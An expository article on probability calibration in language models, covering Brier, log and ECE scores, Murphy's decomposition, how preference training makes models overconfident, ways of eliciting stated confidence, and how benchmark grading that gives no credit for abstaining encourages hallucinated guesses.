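# Calibration in language models, its separation from capability, and its value for forecasting

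## How probability forecasts are scored, and how calibration differs from accuracy

A probability forecast is a number for how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services have long issued these forecasts, and more recently researchers have asked large language models for them on politics, economics, business, science and sport. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 70% to several hundred events and about 70% of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. Perfect calibration means that the same holds for every probability the forecaster uses.

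It is easy to mistake this for being good at forecasting. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and who forecasts 30% every day, is perfectly calibrated and no help at all in choosing a day for a picnic. What this person lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. As Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the definition, a predictor is perfectly calibrated when, for every probability $v$ that it uses,

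$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p = v\,] = v,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. They note that a predictor that always gives the average satisfies this condition. So does an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every event. Calibration alone cannot tell the two apart, and forecasters therefore need other scores beside it.

### The Brier score and the log score

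The most common of these comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who hedge or play the system, because their grade depends on a formula and the formula sometimes favours a forecast they do not believe. He wanted a score that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". In its modern form, for $N$ yes/no events, it is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

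$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones. In his example it rains on 3 of 10 days. A constant forecast of 30% scores 0.42 in his paper and would score 0.21 now.)

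A score with the property that Brier wanted is a proper scoring rule: on average, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is $q$ and reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only at $p = q$. Reporting a probability above or below one's actual belief therefore raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who believed 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating would lower their expected penalty. Brier wrote that, under his rule, a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself"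 if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

The log score, which is also proper, is the average of

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The log score is never above zero, and higher is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.90 and the log score is −3.0. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, but the log score falls to −6.9, and at 0% the log score is minus infinity. For this reason, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) keep all probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, a study of scoring rules as training rewards. Both formulas apply to yes/no events, but a forecast of a quantity, such as next year's growth rate, needs a score for a whole probability distribution.

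### ECE and AUC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration by itself. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin ($\bar p_b$) with the share of its events that happened ($\bar y_b$). ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr| .$$

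AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC), measures discrimination by itself. Pick at random one event that happened and one that did not. AUC is the probability that the forecaster gave the higher number to the one that happened, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac12 P(p_i = p_j), \quad y_i = 1,\; y_j = 0 .$$

An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a calibrated forecaster who halves every probability keeps the same AUC but is no longer calibrated.

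### Two forecasters and 100 events

In a hypothetical set of 100 events, 30 happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives 30 of the events a 90% chance, and 24 of those happen. B gives the other 70 a 5% chance, and 6 of those happen.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.055 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.107 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.611 | −0.376 |
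| AUC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.86 |

B is overconfident at both ends. Events it forecasts at 90% happen 80% of the time, and events it forecasts at 5% happen 8.6% of the time. The weighted gaps are 0.3 × 0.10 and 0.7 × 0.036, which add up to 0.055. A has no gaps. Yet B's squared error is about half of A's, and B also has the better log score and AUC. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports the crudest measure, which it calls accuracy. This counts any forecast above 50% as a "yes" and any other as a "no", then counts how many are right. A gets 70 of the 100 right and B gets 88.

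In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the Brier score that shows where B's advantage comes from. Group the forecasts by value. Let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts with the value $p_k$, let $q_k$ be the frequency with which those events happened, and let $\bar y$ be the overall frequency. Within one group the average squared error is $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$, by the same algebra that proves the score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. The average of the first part over all groups is the miscalibration. For the second part, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses an identity: the average of $q_k(1-q_k)$ over all groups equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the average squared distance of the groups' frequencies from $\bar y$, where each group counts according to its share of the forecasts. This is an instance of the law of total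 variance, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) points out. Put together, the two parts give

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} .$$

Uncertainty depends only on the events, and it equals the score of someone who always gives the base rate. Resolution is the part that reflects discrimination: it grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall average. (Meteorologists call the miscalibration term "reliability", confusingly, since a high value is bad.) For B the terms are

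- uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210
- miscalibration: 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.086)² = 0.004
- resolution: 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.30)² = 0.107

and 0.210 + 0.004 − 0.107 = 0.107. For A, miscalibration and resolution are both zero, which leaves 0.210. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) takes from this a minimum standard for a useful forecast, that its resolution should exceed its miscalibration. B passes easily.

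The two terms also differ in how hard they are to improve. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the miscalibration term equals the amount a forecaster's Brier score would fall if they replaced each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. If B writes 80% in place of 90%, and 8.6% in place of 5%, its Brier score falls from 0.107 to 0.103 and its ECE falls to zero. B needs a record of past forecasts and some arithmetic to make this change. Relabelling would not help A, who would have to learn something about which events will happen.

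Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy a reference. In his example, forecasts of average European summer temperature, nearly half of the measured resolution disappeared once the reference accounted for the previous year's temperature. He used a score for whole distributions, but the point applies here too. A model that beats the base rate on political questions may be using only information that any newspaper reader had.

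Real models show the same split between scores, though it is smaller than between A and B. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of one open model and tested them on 965 questions drawn from news events, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". A constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The version with the best Brier score (0.1648) and the best AUC (0.751) had an ECE of 0.057. Another version had a slightly worse Brier score (0.1653) but a lower ECE (0.043), so choosing by ECE would have selected a different version than choosing by Brier score. These gaps are small and come from one training run per version, so the order could well change if the training were repeated.

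### What calibration is good for

Calibration matters even though its term in the sum is small, because it lets a user rely on the forecast when making a decision. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who loses 0.1 by carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If the chance of rain is $p$, the average loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever $p$ is at least 10%. Applying this threshold to the forecast is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only the forecast if the forecasts are calibrated, but not otherwise.

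Suppose the 100 events are days on which it may rain. A's follower carries an umbrella every day and loses 7.0 in total. B's follower carries one on the 30 days at 90% and loses 6.0. B's miscalibration does no harm here, because the stated 5% and the observed 8.6% are both below the threshold. If the losses change to 0.07 and 0.93, the threshold moves to 7%. B's follower still leaves the umbrella at home on 70 days, although it is now worth taking on those days, and again loses 6.0. A's follower loses only 4.9. B has half A's Brier score, but its forecasts are worse to take at face value for a user whose threshold is between 5% and 8.6%. A recalibrated B would match A at the 7% threshold and do at least as well as A at every other.

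Calibration is also averaged over all of a forecaster's predictions. Gopalan and Hu describe a medical risk score that is calibrated over all patients but badly wrong for a small group with a particular history. The error barely changes the overall figure, but a doctor treating someone in that group should not trust the score.

### Where ECE misleads

Forecaster A showed that someone with no skill can have a perfect ECE, and a similar problem arises when models answer questions. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer and gets 94% of them right has an ECE of 0.01, but its stated confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can make ECE deceptively low when accuracy is high, but still reports ECE because it is easy to interpret and widely used.

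If a model gives a slightly different probability to every event, each probability has only one outcome behind it, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The analyst therefore has to pool neighbouring forecasts into bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how pooling can hide errors that point in opposite directions. For example, in a bin from 60% to 70%, half the forecasts might be 61% for events that happen 69% of the time, and the other half 69% for events that happen 61% of the time. Both halves are wrong by eight points, but the bin's average forecast and observed frequency are both 65%, so it adds nothing to ECE.

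Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme example with two equally common kinds of event, one that never happens and one that always does. A predictor that gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 49.9% to the first kind and 50.1% to the second, its exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, although nobody using the forecasts would notice the change. The binned ECE depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 50% and separates the two kinds, while an odd number puts both in the middle bin, where the errors cancel.

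The choice of bins matters for language models because they concentrate their stated probabilities on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, so moving a bin boundary past one of them can put a large share of the replies in a different bin. For the same set of general-knowledge answers and confidences from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins holding equal numbers of forecasts, it was 0.051.

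No estimator of the squared version of ECE is reliable on finite data without some assumption about that data, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes. ECE can still be used to compare models on the same questions with the same bins, preferably alongside a Brier score and an AUC. But if two papers use different bins, a difference of 0.02 between their ECE values may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

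### Two things called confidence

In the figures above, "confidence" can mean the chance that a model's answer is correct or the chance that a future event will happen. For example, a model may answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra and give a 95% chance that this is correct. It may also give the chance of a future event, and one of Turtel and colleagues' questions is whether the March 2026 report will show that US consumer prices rose at least 4.0% over the year.

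Dai and colleagues explain why these are different problems. In mathematics, for example, uncertainty comes from what the model does not know (epistemic uncertainty), and a perfect system would give the right answer with a confidence of 1. A future event can also carry randomness that no further knowledge removes (aleatoric uncertainty). The best possible forecaster of a fair coin gives 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. For most real events, nobody knows the lowest achievable score. A poor Brier score may mean that the events were close to random or that the forecaster missed a pattern, and Gopalan and Hu point out that you cannot tell which from the score.

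Forecasters can be more or less confident in the probabilities they give. One may reach 60% after long study and another by a rough guess. Dai and colleagues represent this difference as a spread of possible probabilities around 60%, narrow for the first forecaster and wide for the second. Both forecasters get the same score on a single yes/no outcome.

The distinction also affects how to compare models. Forecasters who face the same events share a base rate, so Murphy's uncertainty term is the same for all of them. Models that answer the same questions do not share one, because each produces its own mixture of right and wrong answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out what follows in the simplest case. If a model attaches the same confidence $c$ to every answer and a share $a$ of its answers is right, then

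$$\text{ECE} = |a - c|, \qquad \text{Brier} = c^2 + a(1-2c).$$

Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer. The one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. The one that is right 85% of the time scores 0.05 and 0.13, although both state the same confidence. Across 40 comparisons of real models, Yang and colleagues found that the further one model led another in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). They propose several corrections. One compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and another reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker one's. After these corrections, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse.

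The correction also has problems. The weaker model in the example is worse calibrated by the ordinary definition, since it states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Reweighting answers to 60% accuracy will also make a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy look overconfident. The corrected figures are probably best used to compare how readily two models state high confidence. They do not replace ECE as a measure of whether a user can take a model's stated probabilities literally.

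### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The most direct way to measure its confidence in an answer is to read those probabilities. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the usual formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the question, the model's reasoning and the tokens before it. Longer answers get smaller products, so some researchers take a geometric mean instead. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the answer's letter is enough. The method requires access to the model's internals, though, and is easy to misapply to models that reason before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that a probability read at the first token is not the probability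 of the answer such a model reaches after reasoning.

A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Many commercial systems show the user only text, so the natural way to get a probability is to ask the model to state one as a number. This is called a verbalized probability, and most research on forecasting with language models uses it. The stated numbers cluster at certain values, as Dai and Wang's counts show, and those values are too high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The scale is partly responsible. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2's average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05.

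The remaining common method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. For a forecast, one can instead average the probabilities the model states. Both versions multiply the computation needed, but neither requires access to the model's internals, and counting repeated answers doesn't require the model to state a probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares token probabilities, repeated sampling, stated percentages, and hedging phrases that researchers translate into numbers. It cites earlier work in which hedges were often better calibrated than other methods that use a single query.

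Researchers have not settled which method of getting probabilities from a language model is best calibrated, and Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they held each answer and its verbalized probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. When the answer followed a bare question, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for verbalized probabilities. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the AUC for token probabilities rose to 0.76, above that for verbalized probabilities. The average token probability also rose from 0.15, which was far too low, to 0.73, which was too high. The method with the better ECE changed in 8 of the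 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones. A language model's calibration score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and comparing two models' scores means little unless their probabilities were obtained in the same way.

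## GPT-4 before and after post-training

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In 2023 the main post-training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, and later papers routinely cite the comparison as evidence that a model can lose calibration without losing accuracy.

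OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, it recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of A, B, C and D, then sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted them against the share of options in each bin that were correct. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

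Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used to test it. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. But post-training greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The accuracy figures come from exams and the calibration figures from MMLU, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. The ECE values are also hard to compare with those in other papers, because OpenAI's plot counts all four options and most studies count only the one the model chose. If a model assigns 95% probability to its chosen option and is right 85% of the time, the gap on that option is ten points. The other three options have a combined gap of ten points in the opposite direction, so the average over all four is five points. An ECE of 0.074 on OpenAI's plot could therefore mean a gap of about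 15 points on the answers GPT-4 chose.

GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, though GPT-4's higher accuracy would by itself have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

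### What Anthropic had found a year earlier

Before GPT-4, the evidence on calibration was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The probabilities that the models gave to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, even on logic problems that were hard for the models, and calibration was better in larger models. Across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, there was no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

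However, the result held only when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

For questions without a list of options, Kadavath and colleagues used two measures. The first is P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question helped further, at least for short answers.

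The second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.864.

P(IK) kept much more of its discrimination than of its calibration on other kinds of question. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUC of 0.928 for separating arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it could not, but a mediocre Brier score of 0.194. Adding training on arithmetic and two other tasks raised the AUC only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. Most of that gain must have come from calibration, since the ranking was already close to right. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained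 version gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than a constant 50% would have earned.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment that anticipated OpenAI's plot. They found that their model's probabilities were badly miscalibrated after RLHF. They then applied a temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 2.5, which turns a 99% to 1% split between two options into 86% to 14%, largely repaired calibration on three different tests. This adjustment leaves the order of the options unchanged, so RLHF had evidently made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying its uncertainty estimates.

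### Why preference training concentrates probability

The usual explanation starts with what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining uses the log score. If answer A follows a question in 70% of the relevant text and answer B in 30%, a model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 70%, for the same reason that a forecaster under a proper scoring rule does best by reporting their actual beliefs.

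RLHF has no such property. Suppose raters give A a reward $r_A$ and B a lower reward $r_B$. A model that produces A with probability $p$ earns on average

$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B ,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$, however small A's lead. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, describe it this way: the objective puts probability on the most preferred answers, where pretraining would match the relative frequency of the possible ones. The incentive to exaggerate is the same as under a score based on absolute error.

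In practice developers usually add a penalty, with some weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model's probabilities $p_0$. The best probabilities are then

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} .$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward lead of 1 raises a 70% probability to about 95%. This formula may also explain why a single temperature worked so well for Anthropic's model. If the reward for an answer rises in proportion to the logarithm of its probability under the base model, RLHF raises every probability to a fixed power, which a temperature can undo exactly. Real rewards won't follow this pattern exactly, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can fix.

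None of this explains why a base model should be calibrated about whole answers, when pretraining only scores the next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), offers an argument based on training loss. Suppose a model answers "Paris", in any wording, 70% of the time, and that across all questions where its leading answer has 70% probability, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from the leading answer on those questions. Pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvements remain. They support the other steps with proofs of weaker claims and with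 experiments.

By this argument, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. The argument does not apply to models after RLHF, because RLHF does not minimize the log loss. It also does not apply to models that reason step by step before answering (chain of thought), because on a hard problem the model cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with models of half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters, and their accuracy was uncorrelated with their calibration error. GPT-4 kept its accuracy but lost calibration in post-training,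 and very weak base models are well calibrated despite their low accuracy, so each property can occur without the other.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, but one comparison suggests that only some kinds of post-training cause this. It used three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers and uses the same log loss as pretraining, were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but its result is consistent with the theory and with an experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), where supervised fine-tuning restored a small model's calibration after reinforcement learning had worsened it.

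### Asking the model for its confidence

Even if RLHF distorts the probabilities with which a model produces its answers, the numerical confidence it gives when asked might still be well calibrated. Tian and colleagues tested this on five post-trained models, using 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Most of the companies did not disclose their models' own probabilities, so for comparison the researchers estimated them from the agreement among ten sampled answers. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

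| Model and questions | Agreement among ten samples | Stated probability, one guess | Stated probability, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

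GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated on all three sets. On the two harder sets, the improvement was largest when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Anthropic's Claude 1 benefited less, and with a single guess its stated probabilities were worse calibrated than its samples on two of the three sets.

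The gain from using stated probabilities was mostly in calibration. On trivia, the probabilities estimated from GPT-4's samples had a slightly better Brier score (0.077) than its stated probabilities (0.084) after temperature scaling was applied to both. This suggests that the samples carried at least as much information about which answers were right, but that the probabilities estimated from them needed rescaling. On TruthfulQA, the stated probabilities did better even after temperature scaling.

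In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) judged stated confidence less favourably. They asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated numbers were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, which the researchers suggest may imitate how people talk about confidence. The average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Discrimination improved much less, from an AUC of 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4.

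In one test, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore low (0.064), even though its stated confidence gave no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues found that sampling separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. On the same school mathematics set, GPT-3.5's stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning had an AUC of 0.55, while agreement among five sampled answers had an AUC of 0.93. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the two teams mostly asked different kinds of question. A model that makes a calculation error will probably make a different one next time, so disagreement among its answers suggests a mistake. But it can repeat a popular misconception in all ten samples, and sampling did worst on questions about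 such misconceptions in Tian and colleagues' tests. On law questions, which also depend on knowledge, Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller gain from sampling, with the AUC rising from 0.52 to 0.66.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can cause overconfidence, as preference training does. Examples that agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining made it overconfident, while examples with new knowledge improved its calibration. Real training sets inevitably contain a lot of material that a large model has already seen, so a model with broader knowledge is more prone to this overconfidence.

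The two findings are compatible, although this one complicates the simple view that a proper loss protects calibration. The loss favours calibration on the training examples. If the model already knows nearly all of those answers, the calibrated confidence for them is close to 100%, and the model may carry that confidence over to questions where it is right much less often. Wang and colleagues propose a method that treats known and new examples differently during training. On Llama3-8B, it cut ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning, without reducing performance.

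### Confidence in an answer and in a question

Most of these studies test calibration on whether one particular answer is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this response calibration and distinguishes it from capability calibration, which concerns the chance that the model will solve the question on any given attempt. The two differ because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random and can give a different answer each time.

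If a model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, a perfect judge of single answers would give 100% to each right answer and 0% to each wrong one, while a perfect judge of the model's capability would give 60% to the question. If $\mu$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $s$ is the stated confidence in the question, the expected Brier score against a single attempt splits, as in the proof that the score is proper, into $(s-\mu)^2$ and $\mu(1-\mu)$. Only the first term measures capability calibration. The second comes from the randomness of the model's output, and in the example it adds 0.24 to the score even when the stated confidence is exactly 60%. Yang, Wu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three open models to estimate $\mu$. When one of them, Olmo-3-7B, got a trivia question wrong, its success rate over all attempts at that question could be anywhere from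 near 0% to near 100%.

Which of the two matters depends on the use. Someone about to act on an answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. A system that decides how many attempts to make needs $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 60% and attempts are independent, three attempts will include at least one right answer 94% of the time. The name is new, but the quantity is older than the paper suggests, since in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had already trained P(IK) to predict the share of correct samples.

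### Reasoning models

Current frontier models go through much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 did, and most reason at length before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration under either condition, but the miscalibration can go in either direction. Their base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, although it was often only slightly more common than the various wrong answers. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were overconfident on harder, competition-level problems.

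Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each gives results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration. They name the GPT-4 report as the notable exception, and say their review is illustrative and may have missed isolated cases.

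Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, because repeating OpenAI's plot requires both the base model and its token probabilities, and companies rarely release either for their best models. Outsiders can still measure the confidence a model states. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 far too often, which looks much like what Xiong and colleagues saw in 2023.

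## Tests that let a model say it does not know

Most of the calibration studies so far made a model answer every question. In ordinary use a model can also decline, which is often more helpful than giving a percentage. Someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog wants either the right amount or a warning that the model cannot work it out. Researchers use the term "abstention" for any reply that avoids a definite answer because of uncertainty, including "I don't know" and requests for missing details. To abstain well, a model needs some estimate of its chance of being right and must act on that estimate. It can fail at the second part alone, for instance by stating 30% confidence in an answer and giving the answer anyway.

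### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. If the chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of being right, so under ordinary grading it has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

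Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a threshold $t$, and let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. Answering then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip.) A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9, and a threshold of zero is ordinary grading.

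Tests that penalize wrong answers are old, but most have not stated the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state it, because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. A model that is cautious enough for a penalty of 1 will guess too often when the penalty is 9. They also want the main benchmarks to make this change. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most. Adding a separate test of hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, does little good if every other test rewards guessing.

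The problem begins in pretraining. A base model that has not learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so any date it gives is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a calibrated base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts of this kind should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Post-training has to teach the model to abstain instead of guessing, but ordinary grading gives no credit for abstaining.

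A later paper from the same team puts the incentive to a test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, took four frontier models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and added a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer watching an accuracy ranking would reject it. The researchers then put the grading rule in the prompt, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Now the version with the safeguard scored higher for every model at every threshold. (At zero, where abstaining earns nothing, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two.)

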